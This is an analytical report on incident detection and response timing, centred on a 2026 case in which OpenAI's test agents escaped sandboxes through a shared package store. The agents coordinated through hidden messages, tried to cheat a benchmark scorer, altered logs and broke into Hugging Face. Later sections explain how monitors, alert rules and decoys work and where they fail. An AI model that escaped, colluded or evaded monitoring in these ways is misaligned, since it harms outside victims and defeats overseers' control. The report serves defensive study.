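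| Halve every stage | 5 | 5,000 | 32 |

Halving the notification and decision time saves only half a day, which prevents 5% of the theft in one example and 29% of the infections in the other. Saving half a day before discovery instead would prevent the same amount of harm in each example. Halving the discovery time prevents more harm in the table because discovery is the longest stage, so halving it saves four days. The defender should probably start with the half day if saving it requires only an agreed phone number, while saving the four days would require years of work on record-keeping.

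Both kinds of growth stop when there is nothing left to infect or steal. A company with 500 machines would have lost all of them by the ninth day of the outbreak, so ending it after 9.5 days instead of 10 would save no machines. If the thief's target held only 3,000 records, the harm would be complete after three days, however long the thief stayed.

### A point of no return

For some harms, the only thing that matters is whether the defender acts in time. Let *L* be the time from the start of an incident until it is too late to prevent the harm. Let *D* be the detection delay, *N* the time it takes to notify whoever must act and for them to decide, and *R* the time from that decision until containment takes effect. The defender averts the harm only if

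*D* + *N* + *R* < *L*.

The following three incidents are invented. In the first, an AI agent takes one hour to copy a model's weights to an outside server. In the second, an AI-run attack plants malware in hospitals abroad, where it will encrypt files after three days. In the third, a hidden intruder at a power company needs sixty days to learn how to damage its equipment.

| Incident | *L* | *D* | *N* | *R* | Total delay | Total if *D* were zero | Total if *N* were zero |
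|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 1 hour | 6 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Hospital malware | 72 hours | 6 hours | 80 hours | 12 hours | 98 hours | 92 hours | 18 hours |
| Power company | 60 days | 122 days | 3 days | 7 days | 132 days | 10 days | 129 days |

In the stolen-weights case, the response takes half an hour longer than the theft, so the company would be too late even if it instantly discovered the theft and decided how to respond. Only prevention helps, such as keeping the agent away from the weights or limiting how fast data can leave the network. If the limit stretched the copying to 24 hours, the company could stop it in time even with the existing delay of 9.5 hours.

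The hospitals need faster notification. The AI company notices the attack after 6 hours, but finding the right people abroad and waiting for them to decide to act takes another 80. Noticing the attack immediately would only cut the total from 98 hours to 92, which is still too late. Halving the notification and decision time would cut it to 58 hours, with 14 hours to spare.

At the power company, the outcome depends on earlier discovery. Its detection delay is 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage. Everything else takes ten days, so somebody has to find the intruder before day 50. Halving the delay to 61 days would not help in this case, but discovery after 14 days would leave more than a month to spare.

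The answers depend on the delays as well as on *L*. If the hospital malware had gone unnoticed for four days, faster notification could not have helped. If discovery and notification had taken 60 hours each, with the same 12 hours for the response, eliminating either one would still have left a total of 72 hours, just too late, so the defender would have had to shorten both. Whether emergencies between governments are more like the hospital case or the power company case depends on how long their delays are.

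Defenders seldom know *L* in advance, which makes partial improvements more valuable. Suppose *L* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours. A defender who needs 60 hours in total has a 40% chance of being in time, and cutting 10 hours from any stage raises that chance to 50%. As with harm that grows steadily, an hour saved is worth the same at every stage, so it makes sense to start where an hour is easiest to save.

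The point of no return can also be hard to identify. When a thief steals passwords, the company can still change them before anyone uses them. CrowdStrike reports that in March 2026 intruders used credentials from a compromised programming tool to get into victims' cloud systems within hours, so *L* was a matter of hours from the theft. The owner of stolen model weights has no similar remedy, because they cannot change the thief's copy.

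### Minutes in practice

A February 2026 case shows how the stages can look when defenders do well. CORDIAL SPIDER, another criminal group that phones its victims, obtained an employee's login details and used them a minute later. According to CrowdStrike, its threat hunters began investigating at minute 4, when the intruder registered a new device to approve future logins. They told the customer at minute 10, and the customer had ended the intruder's sessions by minute 19, before any data left. Recognition came between minutes 4 and 10. *D* + *N* was 10 minutes, and *R* was 9.

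Even with instant discovery and notification, the customer's nine-minute response would have been too slow to stop SNARKY SPIDER's theft, which took under five minutes. CrowdStrike presumably chose the customer's case because it went well, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens.

An old security industry rule of thumb allows 1 minute to detect an intrusion, 10 to investigate it and 60 to resolve it. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls the rule obsolete because the average breakout time has fallen to 29 minutes. But a team that took the full 71 minutes would already have been too slow in 2024, when the average was 48 minutes.

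### When the stages do not simply add up

Adding *D*, *N* and *R* assumes that each stage begins when the previous one ends, but in practice they can overlap. If the hospitals had prepared to remove the malware while officials were still deciding, the total delay could have fallen from 98 hours to 86. That would still have been too late, but it would have saved the hospitals if *L* had been slightly longer.

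Automatic containment can act before anyone reads an alert or makes a phone call. In May 2026, an intruder with stolen credentials sent nearly 200,000 requests to a company's AI models in two minutes. CrowdStrike reports that automatic limits then cut the requests to a trickle. When a group linked to Belarus tried to install a remote-control program at a Ukrainian government body in April, CrowdStrike's software terminated the program as soon as it ran. In the invented theft of weights, an automatic block could cut the response time from 90 minutes to seconds, though it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

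Some incidents end without anybody containing them. One of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its attempts. A real agent might run out of time or money, or lose its access when a password expires. Responding faster would then prevent less harm than calculated. A defender who shuts down an agent that was about to fail may also overestimate how much harm the response prevented.

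The point of no return may depend on what the defender does. An intruder who notices an investigation may attack sooner, which shortens *L* and leaves the defender less time to respond. Containment can also fail. CORDIAL SPIDER kept trying to get back in after the customer removed it, and if an intruder succeeded, the timing would start again from the new entry.

*D* and *L* are not independent either. CORDIAL SPIDER usually steals files with a program that opens many of them at once, leaving a pattern that CrowdStrike considers abnormal in most networks. An intruder who slows down to avoid that pattern is likely to be discovered later, but also gives the defender more time to respond after discovery. The calculations for the invented incidents hold *L* fixed while *D* changes, so they can't show which effect is larger.

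## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion from first signal to disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and source code. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so the date and time of most stages are known, which is rare for a break-in by criminals or spies.

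The agents were working on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to learn the worst a model could do. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report attributes most of the intrusion activity to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

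Each agent ran in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the agents shared one service, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran on its own machines so that they could install programs without going online. The store used Artifactory, a JFrog product. The agents discovered they could also use it to leave each other messages and, later, to reach the internet.

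| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an internal team notices forbidden access at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents probing the internal network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders open a security incident and find that the store has an intruder with full control |
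| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems |
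| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

### The signals before July

Agents had written files to the store since at least 20 April, but the first known message came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

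Agents first used the store to reach outside websites at 18:24 on 26 May (all times are UTC). Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what the team concluded or whom it told.

The same evening, agents in an unrelated research project with controlled web access found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. They used these tokens, which work much like passwords, to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion, but its agents were already using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into the company.

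The delay after 26 May also affected the training of OpenAI's next model. OpenAI started training the highly persistent model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. During training, agents could still use the message board and the unintended route to the internet. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, and that the more serious kinds, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply over one training run. If OpenAI had closed the message board in late May, the model might have been less inclined to behave this way in July. It might still have learned the behaviour, since OpenAI believes it grew partly out of legitimate training in teamwork.

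On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, which is a search for machines that accept connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

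OpenAI's detection mostly worked on 27 June. The alert came within about a day of the takeover, and staff read it and correctly described much of what the agents were doing, but they decided to let the activity continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. A likely one is that they expected to see hacking in a test of hacking ability, so a port sweep that would be alarming from an accounting program could look normal from ExploitGym.

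The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The outage drew attention to a takeover that had been under way for more than a week. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found an unauthorised administrator account and software for running commands on the store. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

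According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point, or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders at the company had identified the board eight days earlier. The leaders closed the routes the agents had used, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July with agents that were as prone to try to get out as before. The rebuilt store had been running for less than 47 hours when agents used it to reach the internet again.

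### From the internet to Hugging Face in 76 hours

The agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, when one of them opened a public bug-tracking page. By that afternoon, they had set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. On 9 July they took control of a poorly protected test server that an unrelated customer was running at Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

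At 04:38 on 11 July, 76.5 hours after regaining internet access, the agents obtained confidential information, including internal credentials, from a Hugging Face server. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. At that speed, an alert within roughly 70 hours of the agents regaining access would have been early enough to prevent the break-in, but the alert came after 276 hours. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

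The activity left at least one trace in those three days. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI's account includes no alert from that attempt or from anything else between 8 July and 19 July.

The agents posted Hugging Face's internal credentials on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. They first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day, and by 17:58 they had confirmed that they could run commands on several. This breakout time of under two hours was longer than the 29-minute average CrowdStrike reports for criminals. The agents then gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

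The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

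The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them because of a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Early accounts, such as Hugging Face's, had described a search for the answers themselves.

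The agents also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's machines therefore held fairly plain evidence of what was happening, but somebody had to look for it. No single agent carried out the whole attack, so an analyst reading one agent's actions might have seen only a password appearing on a message board or a failed attempt to open a file.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder

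Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with discovering the intrusion. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security telemetry. Any one of the agents' actions might have passed for a failed request or an error. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early probes were individually too weak to reach the threshold at which staff would escalate them. The system flagged an intrusion when it analysed several signals together.

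The volume of activity made this harder, because the few actions that mattered were easy to miss among thousands of failures. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which had failed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them, or 44%, to 11 July. Only 56 of all the actions involved taking data out, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*.

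The system could also have alerted people sooner. Both noze and Hatagale report, from Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, that the alert did not get the high priority it deserved. They disagree about whether the system combined the signals from several security tools. According to noze, nothing combined them into a single picture while the attack was running. Hatagale writes that the system did combine them but then failed to page the on-call team. Hatagale's version fits better with the original disclosure, in which the company said that correlating the signals exposed the intrusion. If that version is right, some of Hugging Face's delay came after the system had detected that something was wrong.

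The attack also took place mostly over a weekend, since 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face has not said whether this slowed its response, but afterwards it changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

Neither company has published the time at which Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but the delay was at most 57.6 hours (2.4 days). The first leak was at 04:38 on 11 July, and the security team had cut the agents' access by the time of their last recorded action, at 14:14 on 13 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If this means Monday 13 July or later, the delay was at least 43 hours (1.8 days).

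So Hugging Face's dwell time was probably about two days, much shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median but about double Sophos's one-day median for non-ransomware cases in monitored networks. Detection still came too late to prevent much of the damage. The agents downloaded the source code at 00:50 on Monday, some 44 hours after the first leak, so detection on Sunday afternoon might have prevented the download. Catching the intrusion on Saturday morning might have prevented nearly everything, because more than 11 hours passed between the leak of the first internal credentials and the first command on a Hugging Face server, enough time for the company to replace the credentials and close the way in.

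Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, stopped early on 12 July, but they could not establish why. The attack had therefore already slowed considerably when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

### What Hugging Face could not know

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, how they had got in and roughly what they had touched, but not whose agents they were. It considered whether they were running on a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable one that had none. In fact, most of the agents were running on a model that only a few OpenAI employees could use, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the incident to the police, as it would have for a human attacker.

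Little in the traffic identified the operator. The agents worked through the server at Modal and passed instructions through ordinary public websites. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal server while it was fighting off the attack. Those logs let it reconstruct events from 9 July, two days before the agents got into its own network.

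Hugging Face first gave the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody planning one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Without a substitute model, it might not have been able to publish such a full account three days after ending the attack.

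### The alert on OpenAI's own systems

After reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected the data it kept there. Three days passed before either company realised that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

Faster contact between the two companies would not have led OpenAI to admit its role that day, because OpenAI did not yet know it was involved, but a more detailed conversation might have. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's software store. If they already had it on 17 July and had mentioned it, OpenAI could have recognised its own machine two days before its alert. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the name.

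OpenAI's security tool raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July after detecting unusual requests concerning accounts and permissions, made through the software store's roles. The agents making these requests were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Some of the agents ran on another unreleased model. They had found credentials and code that the earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

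OpenAI's discovery therefore depended on the agents misbehaving further after 13 July. If they had stopped, the attack on Hugging Face would have been just as serious, but this alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face's investigators followed up the network name.

The agents continued for hours after the alert. At 14:43 they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An hour and a quarter later, the agents had full control of one of the underlying machines. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Early the next morning, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages.

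At first nothing connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's store. Each company needed the other's evidence to be confident that they were investigating the same incident.

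OpenAI announced its role the next day, before containment was complete. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but found one more copy running on 29 July.

### How long OpenAI took

There are at least three reasonable dates from which to count OpenAI's detection delay.

| Start | Event | Days until the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first reach the internet through the store | 53.7 |
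| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again after the rebuild | 11.5 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face | 8.3 |

Counting from the first message on 12 May would give 68 days, but that seems less reasonable because the agents had not yet got out and were using a login OpenAI had given them.

The 54-day figure depends on treating everything from May to July as one incident. The agents used the same store throughout, for similar purposes, and the model behind most of the July activity had trained while the earlier message board was open. But OpenAI had taken the store offline and rebuilt it in between, and the agents had to find a new flaw. If the rebuild counts as containment, the count should restart on 8 July.

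For much of the 54 days, somebody at OpenAI knew part of what was happening. An internal team noticed the forbidden internet access around when it began, so in one sense the delay was close to zero. The on-call staff knew about the message board after 32 days and could evidently recommend stopping the test. If they count as people able to act, the detection delay was at most 32 days, and the other 22 days followed a decision to let the test continue, which better sensors would not have changed.

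For the renewed activity in July, the delay looks more like an ordinary failure to detect. OpenAI has reported no alert and no employee noticing anything between 8 and 19 July. The 11.5 days are therefore the best measure of how long its agents were loose on the internet without its knowledge. The 8.3 days are the best measure of how long they had been attacking Hugging Face before OpenAI had any sign of trouble, though that sign concerned a different attack. The delay was about nine days if counted until 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face.

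The later stages were much shorter. OpenAI took about a day to connect the alert with Hugging Face and about another day to tell the public. It has not given the hour of either step, so each figure could be off by about half a day. With these rough figures, the time before the alert is about 81% of the total if the count starts on 11 July, 85% if it starts on 8 July and 96% if it starts on 26 May.

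Hugging Face needed about two days to detect the intrusion and then about a week to learn who was responsible, which it learned only because OpenAI called. OpenAI's main difficulty, by contrast, was noticing the activity. It could tell quickly that its own tests were behind the activity on 19 July because it had records of which agents were running. A victim that watches its network closely may notice an intrusion first and still not know which developer's agents are inside, or whom to ask to switch them off.

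Hugging Face's own investigation also helped OpenAI attribute the intrusion quickly. By 20 July, Hugging Face had been investigating for about a week and could confirm the match at once. If it had not noticed the intrusion, the two companies might have needed days to establish what the agents had done there.

### Conflicting dates and missing explanations

Outsiders could not calculate these delays for several weeks. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July said its security team had found unusual activity but did not say when. Reuters then reported that the agent had gone unidentified as the attacker for about a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. The dates OpenAI eventually published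 are close to what Reuters had reported. OpenAI linked the agent to the attack seven days after the attack ended and nine days after it began.

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident the day before. The August report settles most of the conflicts between earlier timelines. Fortune's (2026) timeline of 29 July dates the start of the attack to 9 July, probably because Hugging Face's recovered logs start at 02:28 that day, but OpenAI's records show that the agents were on the internet a day earlier. Willison's timeline gives 16 July as the date of OpenAI's enquiry to Hugging Face, but the report gives 17 July. The dates and delays given here follow the report.

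The two companies' accounts still differ in places. The agents first ran commands on the Modal server at 04:01 on 9 July according to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, and at 08:30 according to OpenAI. This gap of about four and a half hours doesn't affect the delays calculated above, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact minute of every event.

The dates from 11 to 13 July have better support than some others because Hugging Face has its own records of the attack on those days, and Wijk and colleagues could follow it in about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. The agent records gave no times for single actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing. About 7% of these records contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the material.

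OpenAI is almost the only source for the dates of the signals it missed. It limited the outside review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the alert on 19 July. The review's scope also excluded how the company detected and responded to the incident. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were working for the company.

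There is still reason to believe OpenAI's account of the missed signals, because it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI could have made its detection delay look shorter by starting the account on 8 July and leaving out the team that noticed forbidden internet access in May. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI has not explained why the sighting in May led to no effective action, why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why their knowledge of the message board had not reached the leaders who handled the outage. It has announced new rules for escalating such signals and says it is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing. Without those explanations, it is hard to tell whether the staff in June lacked information, authority or time, or had grown used to agents behaving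 this way.

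## Recording activity and raising an alert

OpenAI's machines kept the agents' commands and written reasoning throughout the July attack on Hugging Face, but no program flagged them in time. Many other victims have no useful records, and even a very good monitor cannot detect an incident that left no record.

### What the records need to show

Records are most useful when they show who did what, when, and whether they had permission. For AI systems, Sidhu and colleagues list records of how people used the system, what its agents did, and any changes to the agents' tasks or permissions. They also list organisational records, such as design changes made after release and how staff approved them.

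Permissions matter because a forbidden action can look exactly like a permitted one. If a log contains only the address of a web page that an agent opened, the entry looks the same whether the agent was doing its job or had escaped from a sandbox.

Records also need to show which agent acted. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the software store, so the store's login records alone would have shown all their activity under one user. OpenAI removed this login from new research jobs when it rebuilt the store in early July.

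The agent must not be able to alter the records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic scorer. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. But on 19 July agents stole credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a more determined agent might have been able to interfere with other records.

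### Devices without security software

Routers and other network devices often cannot run security software, which is one reason the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden for so long. These devices can usually still produce basic logs, and Kutscher advises sending the logs to central, long-term storage so that copies survive if a device runs out of space or an intruder wipes it.

A similar gap exists beneath ordinary servers. Many companies run dozens of virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on one physical machine and manage them with software called a hypervisor. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that disable all the virtual machines at once by attacking the hypervisor or its storage directly. Security software inside each virtual machine may record nothing unusual until that machine stops.

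Records kept only inside an AI sandbox don't show what an agent does outside it. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine running its sandbox. OpenAI is now adding sensors to the underlying machines.

### Logs deleted after 90 days

Short log retention makes an old intrusion hard to investigate and can also prevent a company from discovering it. A company that learns in mid-November how to recognise a new kind of intrusion will want to search its old logs for signs of it. If it deletes logs after 90 days, it can search back only to mid-August and would find nothing from an intruder who came in July and left after a week.

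In OpenAI's case, a 90-day retention period would have been slightly too short. Agents wrote their first known file to the software store at 07:59 on 20 April. OpenAI would have deleted the record of it on the morning of 19 July, about four hours before the alert.

Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days. Longer retention takes more storage space and, if the logs contain customers' conversations with a model, reduces the customers' privacy. A company can limit both problems by keeping a short record of each action for years and the full text for a few months, but it would then lose the reasoning that might explain an old incident.

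### Test environments

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they mainly covered its staff's use of coding agents. Research jobs, including the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, often ran without the safeguards that protect its public products.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which specialises in testing dangerous models, seems to have had a similar gap in live monitoring of its riskiest tests. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people that went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests and promised to add real-time monitoring before resuming them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), this monitoring was in place by 1 October.

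One likely reason is that a test has no customers to complain when something goes wrong. Research on monitoring has also paid more attention to public products. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, deliberately limit their discussion of monitoring to systems already in use. Researchers can still leave a monitor on during a test when they switch off the safeguards that block or refuse requests, because a monitor that only raises alerts does not stop a model from showing its abilities.

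### Four ways to raise an alert

To detect an incident, a company can use fixed rules, look for unusual behaviour, have an AI model read the records, or set out decoys. The shortest possible detection delay depends partly on when each check runs.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | When it runs | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One action, or a count over a set period | A match or no match, sometimes with a block | During the action or at set intervals | Almost none for a single action |
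| Departure from normal | Current activity and a history of past activity | A score for how unusual the activity is | Usually soon after the action | The time it takes for enough odd activity to build up |
| AI monitor | Actions, written reasoning or both | A flag, often with a reason | Before, soon after or long after the action | Seconds, or until the next review |
| Decoy | Any use of a fake file, password or machine | An alert | At the moment of use | Almost none once someone touches it |

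### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a record with a condition someone wrote in advance. A rule that checks one action at a time, such as a connection to a forbidden address, can run before the action finishes and block it.

Rules that count events take longer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, reproduce a Microsoft rule that raises a serious incident when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. Suppose calls arrive steadily, none were failing before, and a program checks the rule continuously. If every call suddenly fails, the failure rate for the past hour passes 4% after 2.4 minutes. If one call in ten fails, it takes 24 minutes. If 3% of calls fail, the rule never raises an alert. Microsoft could lower the threshold, but Chen and colleagues point out that this might cause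 more false alarms.

Security staff also use lists of known malicious files and internet addresses. Kutscher writes that these lists are no longer enough on their own, because intruders quickly change the addresses they use and write new malware for particular targets.

Failed attempts can be useful warnings if a rule reports them. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts, presumably by agents, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt software store at about 12:56 on 6 July. An agent succeeded 35 hours later. An alert for every such attempt might have warned staff before any agent got out. But failed requests are common, so the alerts might have been so frequent that staff ignored them. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely used system for this.

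### Departures from normal behaviour

Another kind of program learns from past activity what is normal for a user or machine, and raises an alert when current activity differs too much from that. It does not need a description of the attack in advance. It usually runs soon after the action, because a pattern may take several actions to appear. For example, downloading 5,000 files in an hour is abnormal for most employees, even though downloading one file is normal.

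Kutscher recommends recording activity and raising an alert for unauthorised access to network devices, unusually large batches of automated requests, and suspicious use of the tokens that connect online services. OpenAI's 19 July alert about "unusual" requests concerning accounts and permissions was probably of this kind.

The method works badly if the unwanted behaviour is already part of the history. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages in the software store since May. A program that learned what was normal from the store's records for May and June might have treated the messages as normal too. The method can also raise false alarms, because a new model or test will look unusual on its first day even if nothing is wrong.

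### AI monitors

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that an AI monitor may review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the scorer.

Sidhu and colleagues describe three kinds of monitoring that AI companies use. Fast filters check a model's inputs and outputs in real time. Slower programs examine whatever the filters flag. Separate monitors search stored logs at regular intervals for problems that the filters cannot detect.

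A monitor can prevent an action only if the agent has to wait for the monitor's decision. In an optional mode, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, waits while a second model reviews any command that needs special permissions and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Waiting slows the agent down, so companies have a reason to run longer checks after it has acted.

When a company reviews its logs periodically, most of the detection delay may be the wait for the next review. If reviews are weekly and incidents are equally likely at any time, that wait averages three and a half days. This might be soon enough to catch a spy who stays for months, but it would be far too late to stop an agent that can copy a model's weights in an hour.

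These monitors are also quite new. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake password, a file with a tempting name, or anything else that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Anyone who uses it sets off an alert immediately. False alarms should be rare, although a curious employee or a routine backup program may cause some. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems.

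Fake credentials could work well against agents that collect credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 real credentials in a public dataset and checked that they worked. If Hugging Face had planted a fake one there, the agent would probably have tried it too, raising an alert about 19 hours before Hugging Face's first leak of internal credentials.

Hugging Face would have had to know about the dataset, though, and then it could have cancelled the real credentials. A fake password on the public internet also attracts ordinary thieves, so an attempt to use it would not have singled out this attack. Decoys are more informative inside a company's own systems, where few strangers should be looking. Even there, an intruder who already has the right password may never touch a decoy.

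### Ten incidents in a million sessions

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if real incidents are rare. Suppose an AI company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are real incidents. Its monitor catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions.

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 incidents. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Staff therefore receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real, or fewer than 1 in 100.

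| Incidents caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 10 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 106 | 6 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 19 | 9 | 47% |

Catching every incident barely changes the number of alerts. Flagging a tenth as many harmless sessions greatly reduces it, but a company that does this by requiring stronger evidence for each alert may miss more incidents. In the fourth row of the table, staff have only 106 alerts to read, but the monitor misses four incidents a day instead of one.

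Using two monitors in sequence can improve both figures. Suppose a fast first monitor catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, which gives about 10,000 flags a day. A slower monitor then rereads only the flagged sessions, keeping 95% of the real incidents and 0.5% of the false flags. Staff receive about 59 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the second monitor is a similar model that flags the same harmless sessions, it will remove far fewer of the false flags.

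The result also depends on where the company uses the monitor. In a hacking test with 1,000 sessions and 10 real incidents, the original monitor would catch 9 of the incidents and raise about 1 false alert. It would probably raise more false alerts than that, because legitimate hacking looks like an attack. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless sessions, it would raise about 50 false alerts along with the 9 real ones. That is still a much better ratio than in the company as a whole, so research tests may be a good place to start using it.

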